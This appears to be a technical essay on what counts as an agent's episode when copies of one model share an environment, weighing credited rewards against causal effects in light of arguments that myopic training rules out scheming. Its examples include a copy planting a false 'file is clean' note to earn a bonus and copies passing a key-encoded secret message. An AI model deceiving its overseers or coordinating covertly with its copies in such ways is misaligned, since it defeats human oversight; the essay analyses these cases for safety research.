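# What counts as an agent's episode when copies share an environment: credited rewards or causal effects

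## Episodes, rewards and copies of one policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, a program or a person scores what happened with a number called a reward, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Developers usually divide this process into episodes. In each episode, they set the environment to a starting point, let the system act for a while, and stop before starting over. When one system acts alone, its episode clearly includes everything between one restart and the next.

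Suppose two copies of a coding model, meaning two running instances of the same trained model, work in one repository, the shared store of files that makes up a software project. Copy A fixes a bug, gets a score from an automatic test suite, and stops. An hour later, copy B builds a feature on top of the files A changed and gets its own score. B's work is easier if A left the files in good order than if A left a mess. Because A's work affects B's after A has stopped, the example raises the question of where A's episode ended.

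A's episode may have ended with A's own score, because that is the only reward the training algorithm used to adjust A's actions. A decision's credited episode is the set of rewards that training credits to it. Or A's episode may have extended into B's work, since B's score would have been different if A had acted differently. A decision's causal episode is the set of outcomes that would have been different if the decision had been different. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) built a formal language for such questions in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. In this example the two episodes end an hour apart, but on a long project with hundreds of copies they could end months apart.

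The gap matters because of an argument about safety. Some AI researchers worry that a trained system could come to want things in the world at large, and play along with its developers until it is in a position to get them. One reply is that training makes systems myopic, meaning indifferent to outcomes beyond some boundary. Rewards arrive only within an episode, so training gives no push towards caring about anything after it, and a system with no stake in next month has no reason to scheme for next month. All of this depends on where the episode stops. If A's episode stops at A's own score, a myopic A has no reason to prepare the ground for B, let alone to help B hide something from the developers. If it takes in everything A affects, a perfectly "myopic" A may work for the sake of B, and of the copies that come after B, for as long as the project runs. The reply would then rule out much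 less than it seems to. (It has another gap as well: a training objective can be myopic while the system that comes out of training is not.)

### One agent

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything that affects what can happen next. For a repository, the state might be the contents of every file. The agent takes an action, such as an edit. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. An observation is the part of the state the agent sees. A coding model rarely reads a whole repository, so its observation might be the few files it has opened. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, or π(a | o) when the agent has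 only an observation o.

The agent's aim is the return, which adds up the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If γ = 0.9 and R_{t+3} is 10, that reward adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full, and the return stays finite as long as the rewards stop at some point. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and reinforcement learning textbooks call such an agent myopic. AI safety writers use the word more widely. They distinguish per-step myopia, the textbook kind, from per-episode myopia, where the agent cares about every reward up to the end of the episode and none after it. The safety argument above concerns per-episode myopia, so any vagueness in "the end of the episode" makes the argument vague too.

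### Several agents

A Markov decision process has exactly one learner, and anything else that acts is part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) calls this view solipsistic. It fits copy B badly because training keeps changing the weights B runs on, partly using A's own experience.

Littman turned to an older model that drops the restriction. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, had introduced it; Attia and Oliu-Barton, in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman used the name Markov game, and both names remain in use. Formally it is a tuple

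$$(N,\; S,\; A_1, \dots, A_n,\; T,\; R_1, \dots, R_n,\; \gamma)$$

in which

- N is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n, and S is the set of states;
- A_i is the set of actions open to agent i;
- T is the transition function, which takes the current state and one action from every agent and returns a probability for each possible next state;
- R_i is agent i's reward function, which also takes the state and everybody's actions;
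- γ is the discount.

Each agent i tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of its own rewards. With one agent, the model is a Markov decision process, and with one state, it is an ordinary game described by a payoff table. The same model covers turn-taking if a waiting agent's only available action is to do nothing. If the copies see different parts of the state, the modeller adds an observation for each copy.

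Shapley's original games were narrower than this. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* describes them as two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and every step has a non-zero chance of ending the game whatever the players do. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows that this chance of stopping bounds the expected total payoff. If no single payoff is larger than M, and the game stops with probability at least s at each step, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which equals M/s. The factor (1 − s) plays the same role as γ in the return, and Littman interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Shapley's model therefore included termination from the start, with the game ending for both players at once.

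A and B can both do well in the repository, so a game of pure opposition is the wrong model for it. Littman remarked that restricting his paper to two opposed players made it impossible to study cooperation. The wider class of games allows any number of players and puts no constraint on how their rewards relate. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, this class goes back to Fink, who extended Shapley's result on the existence of stable strategies to it.

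For the question about A and B, the most important feature of the tuple is that it has a separate reward function for each agent. The tuple doesn't specify which of these functions a training algorithm should use. The assumption that each agent pursues its own sum of rewards is not part of the game's definition. A developer who runs two copies of one model could train both on R_1 + R_2 in the same Markov game.

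### What a reset fixes

In textbook usage, an episode is the stretch of interaction between two resets, and it ends at a terminal state. The environment then resets to a standard starting state, or to one drawn at random from a fixed set, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. The return includes rewards only up to the final step T.

This is enough for a single agent. An action can affect only the rewards between its own step and T, and the return sums those same rewards. The reset ends credit and influence at the same time, so there was little reason to ask which one defined the episode.

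With several agents, the rewards of one episode form a grid with a row for each step and a column for each agent. A reset determines which row is last, but not which columns an agent is trained on. In Littman's experiment, two players played soccer on a four-by-five grid. When the player with the ball stepped into the correct goal, that player scored a point, the board returned to its opening position, and possession went to one side at random. Both players share each episode between resets, and one receives +1 while the other receives −1. With the same resets, a player trained on its own column can learn to score and avoid conceding, but a player trained on the sum of the columns has nothing to learn, because every episode totals zero whatever anybody does.

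In a real repository, even the end of an episode can be unclear. When A finishes, the developers may wipe A's context (the text the model has read and written so far) but leave the files as they are. A's run is over by any ordinary standard, but the environment hasn't been reset, so B starts from whatever A left behind. The textbook condition that each episode begins independently of the previous one then fails.

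### How a reward changes a policy

The step from rewards to changed behaviour is easiest to see in the oldest and simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and not by way of a table of estimated values. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named it REINFORCE. In current notation, after an agent has observed o and taken action a, the update is

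$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and α is a small learning rate. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely when the model observes o. The factor (G − b) sets the size and sign of the step, where G is the reward or return attached to the action. The baseline b is any number that does not depend on which action the agent chose, and is commonly a running average of past rewards. The update makes an action more likely if its G is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

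Suppose a policy has a single weight and two actions, each with probability 0.5, and α is 0.1. The agent picks action 1, and G − b is 2. Under Williams's formula for this kind of unit, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, which raises the probability of action 1 to about 0.525. If G − b were 4, the probability would rise to about 0.55, and if it were −2, the probability would fall to about 0.475. For small steps, the change in probability is nearly proportional to G − b.

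Williams proved that the average of these noisy updates over many trials never points away from higher expected reward, and that with one learning rate α for all weights, it equals α times the gradient of expected reward. The proof takes the reward as given. Williams treated each unit in his networks as a learning agent, but all units received the same single reward signal, so he didn't have to decide which reward belonged to which unit.

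He did face a milder form of the question, about time. His version for longer episodes delivers one reward at the end and attaches it to every action along the way. He noted that this spreads credit or blame evenly over the whole past and learns very slowly. For rewards that arrive during the episode, he suggested a potentially better method, which uses the fact that a reward can depend only on what came before it. So even with a single agent, the designer chose what number to attach to each action.

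Copies add another choice. Two copies share weights when one set θ runs them both. Littman's soccer players, by contrast, were identical in design but kept separate tables of values, so what one player learned was not written into the other. With shared weights the algorithm gathers the decisions of all copies and adds up their updates:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_i \sum_t (G_{i,t} - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})$$

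Williams derived the sum over steps t by treating one network used at k steps as k networks with equal weights. The sum over copies i applies the same reasoning to copies, so if an edit by A earns a high number, B also becomes more likely to make such an edit in a similar spot. The copies can still behave differently at any given moment, because they observe different things and draw their actions at random. The number G_{i,t} must still be supplied, and it could include only copy i's own rewards or every copy's.

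### The repository game

A toy version of the coding example has two copies of one policy, three steps and no discounting (γ = 1). The shared file starts out untidy.

1. Copy A either tidies the file, at a cost of 1 (a reward of −1), or leaves it alone, at no cost.
2. Copy B sees the file and either uses it or rewrites it. Using it earns B a reward of 3 if the file is tidy and 0 if it is not. Rewriting it earns B a reward of 1 in either case.
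3. A receives a bonus m if B used the file, and nothing if B rewrote it. Nobody acts at this step.

After step 3 the environment resets, the file is untidy again, and a new round begins. There are four ways a round can go:

| A's action | B's action | A's total reward | B's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| tidies | uses | m − 1 | 3 |
| tidies | rewrites | −1 | 1 |
| leaves | uses | m | 0 |
| leaves | rewrites | 0 | 1 |

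The training designer chooses the bonus m. If m = 0, nothing B does changes A's rewards, but if m is positive, part of A's reward depends on B's choice and arrives only after B has made it. A gets the bonus whenever B uses the file, even if the file is untidy.

The game fits the Markov game tuple with two agents if the state records whether the file is tidy and, after step 2, what B did with it. The shared policy has to cover three situations: A with an untidy file, B with a tidy file, and B with an untidy file. By the textbook definition, the episode is all three steps for both A and B.

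## The episode as the rewards that training credits

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming stretch of activity, such as a game of chess or one user's conversation with a chatbot, that a developer has decided to call an episode and rewards at the end. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively penalises the model for failing to optimise. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care what happens after that period.

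Carlsmith illustrates the second idea with dates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, no update to the model can have depended on an action's effects more than six months later, because the updates had stopped by then. The incentivized episode is therefore at most six months long, and it could be far shorter.

The two kinds of episode often coincide. Developers tend to end an episode where a reward arrives, where the environment resets, or where the model has no obvious way to affect what follows. But Carlsmith warns against assuming that the two match. His example is language models, which learn by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A developer might call each prediction an episode and conclude that training never pushes the model to think further ahead. As Carlsmith understands it, that would be wrong, because in the usual design the computation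 a model does at one token also feeds its predictions of later tokens, and training adjusts that computation to improve those predictions too.

Carlsmith also concedes that his definition has a weakness. Suppose a company wants a model to pursue its long-term profit, and each day rewards the actions that look best for that goal. If the company judges well, the policy that earns the most daily reward may be one that pursues profit over many years. A goal with no time limit might also be simpler than a limited one, and leave the model more capacity for earning reward. Carlsmith grants that in such cases it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer goal. He still classes the goal as "beyond-episode", because the updates respond directly only to the short stretch. He admits that "defining this precisely might get tricky" and leaves that work to others.

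Anyone with the training code can work out which outcomes an update responds to, because the algorithm determines them. It is much harder to work out which goals the model ends up with, and the two questions are worth keeping separate.

### Writing the set down

The REINFORCE update multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by a number G_{i,t}, which the designer has to supply for copy i's action at step t. To credit a reward to an action is to let that reward enter this number. In most variants of the method, the number is a weighted sum:

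$$G_{i,t} = \sum_j \sum_k w_{i,t}(j,k)\, r(j,k)$$

Here r(j,k) is the reward that copy j collects at step k, and w_{i,t}(j,k) is the weight the designer gives that reward when crediting copy i's action at step t. (A reward that an action earns at once has k = t here. The textbook return gives the same reward the label t + 1.) The credited episode of the decision is the set of pairs with non-zero weight:

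$$E_{i,t} = \{(j,k) : w_{i,t}(j,k) \neq 0\}$$

The credited episode is a set of copy-and-time pairs, so it need not be an interval of time. In the repository game, A's bonus m arrives at step 3, after B's turn. If training credits A only with A's own rewards, A's credited episode is (A,1), (A,2) and (A,3). It excludes B's reward at step 2, even though that reward arrives between steps 1 and 3. Carlsmith's incentivized episode is a unit of time, and A's runs from step 1 to step 3, so a reader could mistakenly take it to cover everything that happens between those steps, including how well B does. This mistake can't arise with a single agent, because all the rewards are its own.

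A few choices of weight are common. To see what each does, take A's decision with m = 2, and suppose B uses a tidy file with probability 0.9 and an untidy one with probability 0.1. For a choice between two actions, with probabilities p and 1 − p and one weight that shifts the balance between them, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for the first action and −p for the second. If the first action earns an average credit of c₁ and the second c₂, the average update is

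$$\alpha\,[\,p(1-p)\,c_1 - (1-p)\,p\,c_2\,] = \alpha\, p(1-p)(c_1 - c_2)$$

so only the difference between the two credits matters.

With the discount at zero, the weight is 1 for the pair (i,t) and 0 for every other pair. A's credited episode then contains only (A,1). Tidying earns −1 and leaving the file alone earns 0, so training pushes A towards leaving it.

Under own-return credit, each copy's actions are credited only with that copy's rewards. The weight is γ^{k−t} for j = i and k ≥ t, and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, tidying earns A an average of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and leaving the file earns 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so training now pushes A towards tidying.

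Under team credit, each copy's actions are credited with the sum of all copies' rewards. The weight is γ^{k−t} for every j when k ≥ t, so A's credited episode grows to include all six pairs. B earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 after A tidies, and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 after A doesn't tidy. Adding A's own rewards brings these averages to 3.6 and 1.1.

The fourth case strains the definition. Many algorithms don't wait for later rewards to arrive. The developers train a second model, often called a critic, to predict the reward still to come from a given state, and credit each action with its immediate reward plus the prediction:

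$$G_{i,t} = r(i,t) + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1})$$

V is the critic's estimate and s_{t+1} is the state that follows the action. Once the critic predicts A's later rewards accurately, V is 1.8 for a tidy file and 0.2 for an untidy one, and the credits are 0.8 and 0.2, as under own-return credit. A therefore won't learn what it learned with the discount at zero. But the formula contains no later reward from this round, so read literally, the credited episode is only (A,1) again. The sensible fix is to count the pairs whose rewards the critic learns to predict, and to mark them as estimated. Which pairs those are depends on the critic's training target. A critic that learns to predict both copies' rewards gives credits of 3.6 and 1.1 again.

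| Credit for A's action | Credited episode | Average credit for tidying | Average credit for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount zero | (A,1) | −1 | 0 |
| Own-return credit | (A,1), (A,2), (A,3) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Team credit | all six pairs | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Accurate critic for A's own rewards | (A,1), with (A,2) and (A,3) estimated | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A critic's predictions come from earlier rounds, so an update that uses them in place of rewards can respond for a while to how B used to act. Suppose B used to rewrite every file but now uses every tidy one. The critic's estimate for A after tidying starts at 0, and each round in which A tidies corrects a tenth of the error. The estimate takes seven such rounds to pass 1, the point at which it offsets the reward A loses by tidying. Until then, training discourages A from tidying, even though tidying already increases A's total reward.

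A critic can also carry credit past the end of a run. When developers cut a run off at a step limit, they may add the critic's estimate of future reward from the final state, so that the last action isn't treated as though no reward could follow it. The last action then receives credit for rewards that this copy will never collect. If the developers trained the critic on the rewards that later copies earned from files in that condition, A's credited episode extends to those copies' rewards, even though A's own run has finished.

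Processes other than gradient updates also shape a model. Carlsmith describes a deliberately unrealistic scheme in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, with ordinary updates along the way, and the developers keep whichever agent does best in the final game. This selection would favour an agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, whatever rewards the updates credited. The selection step has its own credited episode, the rewards of game 100, which it credits to everything the agent did before. An account of a training run therefore needs a separate set of credited rewards for each process that changes or selects the weights. Carlsmith thinks such outer loops may exert much less selection pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. He is more willing to ignore less clearly defined loops, such as researchers trying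 many algorithms and keeping those that work.

### Rewards the action cannot change

A reward can have a non-zero weight in an agent's training updates and still make no difference on average. If a developer uses team credit for two copies in sealed environments, where neither can affect the other, every update for A includes B's reward, but this doesn't systematically change A's behaviour.

The proof takes a few lines. Let o be the observation, a the action, and r a credited reward whose average, given o, is the same whichever action the copy takes. Its average contribution to the update is

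$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \mid o\,] &= \mathbb{E}[r \mid o] \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \\
&= \mathbb{E}[r \mid o] \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \\
&= \mathbb{E}[r \mid o]\; \nabla_\theta 1 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The first line weights each action by its probability and moves the average of r outside the sum, which is valid because that average doesn't depend on a. The second line follows because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The last line holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Multiplying r by a weight w doesn't change this result unless w depends on the action. The baseline b doesn't change it either, because b doesn't depend on the action.

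This result also covers rewards that arrived before the action. If a designer credits B's choice at step 2 with the whole round, the sum includes any reward from A's action at step 1. B's choice can't change that reward, so including it adds noise to the training signal but nothing on average. If a hundred copies act in sealed environments and earn independent rewards with equal variance, the variance of G is a hundred times as large under team credit as under own-return credit, while the useful part of the signal is no larger.

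The same algebra resolves a doubt that Carlsmith leaves open in a footnote. He imagines an agent that each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. The day is the intuitive episode, and training credits each action with only that day's reward. He thinks plain policy-gradient methods learn to take the 1, and he cites a test with simple agents by Krueger and colleagues, but he isn't sure why this happens. If the agent can't tell whether yesterday's agent was generous, a day that starts with a gift brings much more reward than expected, and training would seem to reinforce whatever policy leads to such days.

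Suppose the policy gives half the time, so that the average reward is 5.5, and use that as the baseline. The four possible days are equally likely:

| Yesterday's agent | Today's agent | Reward | Push towards giving, before the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave | gives | 10 | (10 − 5.5) × 0.5 = +2.25 |
| gave | takes | 11 | (11 − 5.5) × (−0.5) = −2.75 |
| took | gives | 0 | (0 − 5.5) × 0.5 = −2.75 |
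| took | takes | 1 | (1 − 5.5) × (−0.5) = +2.25 |

The average push is −0.25, away from giving. Carlsmith is right that a good day produces strong reinforcement, but it reinforces whatever today's agent did, and today's agent is as likely to have taken as to have given. The inherited 10 therefore cancels out on average, leaving only the forgone 1. This holds even if the developers update the weights every night, because yesterday's gift is already settled when today's agent draws its action. With a gift of 1,000, the average push would still be −0.25, but single days would push by about 250 in either direction, so a short training run could drift far by chance.

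### Conditions on the result

The proof assumes that each copy draws its action using fresh randomness that nothing else shares. Each decision is then a randomised experiment, so if the average of r given o differs between two actions, the action must have caused the difference. Facts about the environment that the copy can't see don't bias this comparison, because they can influence the action only through o.

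Shared randomness breaks this. Computers generate random choices from a starting number called a seed. Suppose A and B run from the same seed in separate repositories. Each chooses x or y with probability 0.5, and the shared seed makes their choices always match. In B's repository x earns 1 and y earns 0, while in A's neither earns anything. Under team credit, A's choice of x always comes with a reward of 1 and its choice of y with 0, so the average push towards x in A's situation is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. With independent draws it would be zero. Training therefore teaches the policy to choose x in A's situation, where x has no effect on reward, because A's choice always matched B's.

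The data must also be fresh, meaning that the policy being updated is the one that chose the actions. Suppose an old version of the policy chose x half the time, the current version would choose it with probability 0.8, and every action comes with an irrelevant reward of 1. The average push toward x is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, so the reward pushes the policy away from x despite carrying no information about it. Multiplying each old action's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one brings the average back to zero. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that takes several updates from each batch of experience, uses this ratio but limits its effect when it gets too far from 1, so the result is only approximate for that algorithm. A good baseline hides much of the error by subtracting the constant part of the reward.

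The last condition is that the policy stays fixed from the action until the last reward credited to it. Suppose A runs on Monday, the developers update the weights overnight on A's results, and B runs on Tuesday on the new weights. The developers then credit Monday's action with Tuesday's reward as well. Even if A never touched B's repository, A's action affected B's reward through training, because it changed Monday night's update, which changed how B behaves. Rewards that were settled before the action don't have this problem, which is why the nightly updates were harmless in the example of the daily gift.

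The result is also specific to one family of algorithms. Q-learning, which learns to estimate each action's value and prefers actions with high estimates, doesn't use this update, and in the same experiments by Krueger and colleagues it sometimes learned to give.

### Overseers who predict

In the cases so far, a later consequence could affect an update only if it had already happened or if the critic had seen similar consequences in earlier rounds. A human overseer's prediction can also let a later consequence affect an update. In a case Carlsmith describes, a model acts, a skilled overseer predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually bring, and the developers update the model on that prediction before any coins have arrived. If the overseer predicts perfectly, the update is the same as if the developers had waited for the coins. Carlsmith recognizes that this makes the boundary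 awkward, because if the incentivized episode extends to the coins when training waits for them, it plausibly should extend equally far when training doesn't. He still excludes the case, because in his usage updates are sensitive to a consequence only if the consequence occurs first and the updates then respond to it.

The repository game gives a reason to accept his ruling. An overseer could replace A's bonus at step 3 with an immediate reward by inspecting the file and giving A 2 times the estimated chance that B will use it. If the estimates are right, A's average credit is still 0.8 for tidying and 0.2 for leaving the file, as under own-return credit. The two schemes therefore push the policy equally hard on average for these two actions, but A's credited episode is now only (A,1). Single updates still differ. Under own-return credit, tidying earns +1 if B uses the file and −1 if B rewrites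 it, while under the overseer's scheme it earns 0.8 every time.

Suppose A has a third action, which is to leave the file untidy and add a note claiming that it is clean. The note doesn't reduce A's reward, and it persuades B to use the file every time. Under own-return credit, A gets the bonus whenever B uses the file, so the note earns 2, far more than honest tidying. Under the overseer's scheme, the note earns 2 only if the overseer expects it to work and rewards it anyway. An overseer who doesn't foresee the note's effect gives 0.2, and one who does can refuse to reward it. Training on actual consequences can therefore reinforce a method of producing them that nobody thought of, while training on predictions can reinforce only what the predictor expected, rightly or wrongly. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method, relies on this difference.

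Even if predictions are excluded, the critic's estimated pairs belong in the credited episode, because the critic learns its predictions from consequences that really occurred. If a note misleads B today, the resulting bonus raises the critic's estimate for files with notes in them, which raises the credit A receives for writing notes in later rounds. Today's consequence causes those later updates, so Carlsmith's criterion seems to include them, even though today's update used only a prediction. Whether a human overseer's estimated pairs also belong depends on whether she follows up on old cases and revises her judgement, which the formula for G does not show.

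### From credited rewards to goals

Carlsmith writes that the most salient reason to doubt that far-reaching goals will arise naturally is that, by definition, the gradients don't directly pressure a model to have them. In a long reply on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects to the words "by definition", arguing that a definition can settle which outcomes cause the updates but not which goals the updates favour. The commenter suggests that "incentivizing episode" would be a better name, since only the episode does the incentivizing. One would expect training to favour caring about the episode, but no definition can show that it favours nothing else.

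The reply supports this with an admittedly contrived case. Researchers pick any date and, before it, reward the model for behaviour that most suggests it cares about what happens afterwards. If they have excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings, they could instead reward the internal patterns that make up such caring. Every reward arrives before the date, yet the procedure exists to produce a model that cares about what comes after it. The author says that a definition is misleading at the very least if it implies that this training exerts no direct pressure towards long-range goals. The real worry is about correlations of the same kind that nobody designed or noticed. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether an incentive is direct, because someone who keeps x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they were trying to control.

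The author also distinguishes constraints from pressures. Training constrains a model to have a far-reaching goal if high reward within the episode is impossible without one, which the author expects to be rare. Training exerts pressure toward such a goal if the goal is merely more likely among models that earn high reward. The author expects this to be common, though training on deliberately chosen hard cases might overcome the pressure.

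The reply is right about the phrase "by definition", as the repository game shows. Let m = 2, and let B always use a tidy file and never an untidy one. Suppose one version of A wants the bonus, and another wants the files in good order for whoever comes next, whether this afternoon or in ten years. Both tidy in every round, both earn 1, and the credited episode is the same three pairs for each, so the rewards don't favor either version. Which one emerges depends on other things, such as which goal the model can represent more easily and what it was like before this training began.

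Carlsmith grants most of this. A model that earned coins within ten-minute windows could come to want coins for all time, since that goal may do just as well in training. He points out that goals don't come with time limits, and that a model given five minutes for a maths problem may still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. He also doubts that models will count time as developers do. A model might learn that it has a budget of 100 clicks, and it is unclear how many days that would mean once the model works in the outside world. He takes this as a further reason to expect goals that outlast the episode.

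He defends a narrower claim than the phrase suggests. Within the limits he sets, a model can ignore everything after the episode without losing any reward, and training penalises a goal that extends beyond the episode whenever it leads the model to give up reward inside the episode. His example is a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. Something similar happens in the repository game when m = 0, because A then loses a point each time it tidies and never recovers it. If A tidies because it wants good files for its successors, the updates under own-return credit push it towards leaving the mess.

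This penalty works only where the two goals lead to different actions during training. Carlsmith suggests creating such cases by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, then training against the second choice. He expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand, and still wants coins for all time, may turn down the later coins because it can see that training would penalize that choice. He also leaves open the possibility that training could lengthen the model's horizon. A goal that extends beyond the episode could give the model a reason to perform well in training, and gradient descent might then favor a longer horizon because it raises reward within the episode. But gradient descent moves in very small steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and he is not sure that a series of such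 steps leads to a longer horizon.

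## The episode as everything an action affects

A developer can move the boundary of a credited episode by editing the training code, but this doesn't change the environment or A's effect on B's work. If A leaves the file untidy, B finds it untidy whether or not training credits A with B's score. Determining exactly what A's action affects requires a model of the environment and a rule for changing one thing in it.

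### Changing one decision

The usual rule comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) builds on it to study what an AI system stands to gain by influencing its surroundings. In a structural causal model, every variable has a function that computes its value from other variables and a random input of its own. To intervene on a variable, the modeller replaces its function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x in this way.

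"Everything else fixed" therefore means that the functions are fixed, while values downstream can still change. If the modeller sets A's action to tidying, the file becomes tidy and B sees it. B follows the same policy as before, but may choose a different action because the file is tidy.

The causal episode of copy i's decision at step t, after observation o, is then the set of outcomes whose probabilities depend on which action the modeller puts in:

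$$C_{i,t} = \{\,Y : P(Y \mid o, do(a_{i,t}=a)) \neq P(Y \mid o, do(a_{i,t}=a')) \text{ for some } a, a'\,\}$$

In the shared-seed example, B is observed to earn more whenever A chooses x, but intervening to make A choose x changes neither the seed nor B's choice. B's reward is therefore outside A's causal episode, even though team credit reinforces A for it.

Testing one outcome at a time can miss an effect. Suppose A and B share a random key bit, and A leaves B a secret one-bit message by adding the key to it and writing the result in the file (with 1 + 1 counted as 0). The file is equally likely to contain 0 or 1 whichever message A chose, so by the formula it is outside A's causal episode, even though B uses the key to read the message from it. Holding the random inputs fixed as well as the functions detects the effect, because for any given key a different message gives a different file.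 As Hammond and colleagues explain in their account of Pearl's work, this stricter comparison requires knowing the functions themselves, while an experiment on many runs gives only probabilities. For a single reward the formula is enough, because the average policy-gradient update depends only on the average reward that follows each action.

A modeller also has to decide whether the other agents can adapt. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made after the agents have settled on their policies from interventions the agents know about beforehand. In their simplified model of the British home insurance market, two firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. The regulator proposed to ban such differences and expected renewing customers to pay less. But firms that know about the ban choose new prices, which are £288 and £250 in the model, so renewing customers pay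 more.

An intervention on a single edit by A happens after the policies are set. B's weights are already in place when B starts work, and B can't redesign its policy in response to the edit. If developers later retrain the model on A's results, the retraining is another effect of A's edit, and a complete causal model would include it.

### The game as a diagram

An influence diagram shows which variables in a decision problem depend on which. Its nodes are joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Chance nodes stand for features of the environment, decision nodes for choices, and utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows, for rewards. Arrows into a decision node are called information links. When the agent chooses, it knows only the values of the nodes these links come from. A decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which then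 serves as its function. Once every decision has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and the modeller can intervene on it.

Koller and Milch extended these diagrams to games in 2003 by assigning each decision node and each utility node to a particular agent. They wanted a compact way to write down and solve games, since a diagram can be exponentially smaller than the tree of all possible moves. Arrows between chance nodes in their version need only express statistical dependence. Hammond and colleagues added the requirement that the arrows be causal, and the repository game needs this stronger reading:

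| Node | Type | Owner | Arrows in from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's choice | decision | A | none |
| A's cost | utility | A | A's choice |
| File | chance | none | A's choice |
| B's choice | decision | B | File |
| B's reward | utility | B | File, B's choice |
| A's bonus | utility | A | B's choice |

A's choice needs no information link because the file always starts untidy. The arrow into A's bonus disappears if the developers set the bonus to zero. The diagram has no node for the weights that A and B share. Adding one, called a policy node, changes some of the answers.

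A node's descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forward. The descendants of A's choice are the other five nodes, and the descendants of B's choice are B's reward and A's bonus. A decision can't affect an outcome that isn't its descendant, because computing the outcome's value never uses the decision.

An action may still leave some of its descendants unchanged. Suppose B rewrites every file whatever its condition. Then A's choice changes A's cost and the file, but B's choice, B's reward and A's bonus stay the same. Two effects can also cancel, for instance if A's comments save B two minutes of thinking but take two minutes to read. So the arrows give an upper limit on the causal episode, and the exact set depends on the policies. Early in training, when B still rewrites everything, A's causal episode has two members. Once B learns to use tidy files, it has five,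 even though nobody has changed the environment or the training code. A credited episode changes only when a developer edits the rule that defines it.

### Rewards only, or all outcomes

"Everything an action affects" can mean only the rewards it affects or all the outcomes it affects. In the diagram, the rewards that A's choice can affect are its cost, its bonus and B's reward. The second meaning also includes the file and B's choice.

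The narrower reading closely resembles team credit in training. Given fresh randomness and fixed policies, rewards that an action can't change cancel out of the average update. Team credit for every later reward therefore gives A the same average update as credit for only the rewards in A's causal episode. Under the narrower reading, the episode also ends at the last reward anybody hands out.

When an episode includes every outcome an action affects, its end is much harder to find. Suppose a long line of copies works on the file after A. Each copy leaves a tidy file tidy with probability 0.95, and tidies an untidy one with probability 0.05. The first copy finds a tidy file with probability 1 if A tidied and 0 if A didn't. Each handover multiplies the difference between these probabilities by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so after k handovers it is 0.9 to the power k. A's choice still shifts the chance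 of a tidy file by 35 percentage points after ten handovers, and by about half a point after fifty. The difference never reaches zero, so every later state of the file belongs to A's causal episode.

One could end the episode where the effect becomes small. A threshold of ten percentage points would end it after 22 handovers, and a threshold of one point after 44, but the environment gives no reason to choose either. The total effect on reward, however, is finite without a cutoff. If each copy earns r more when it finds the file tidy, A's tidying adds r(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10r over an endless line of copies. This sum would grow without limit if the copies never undid each other's work.

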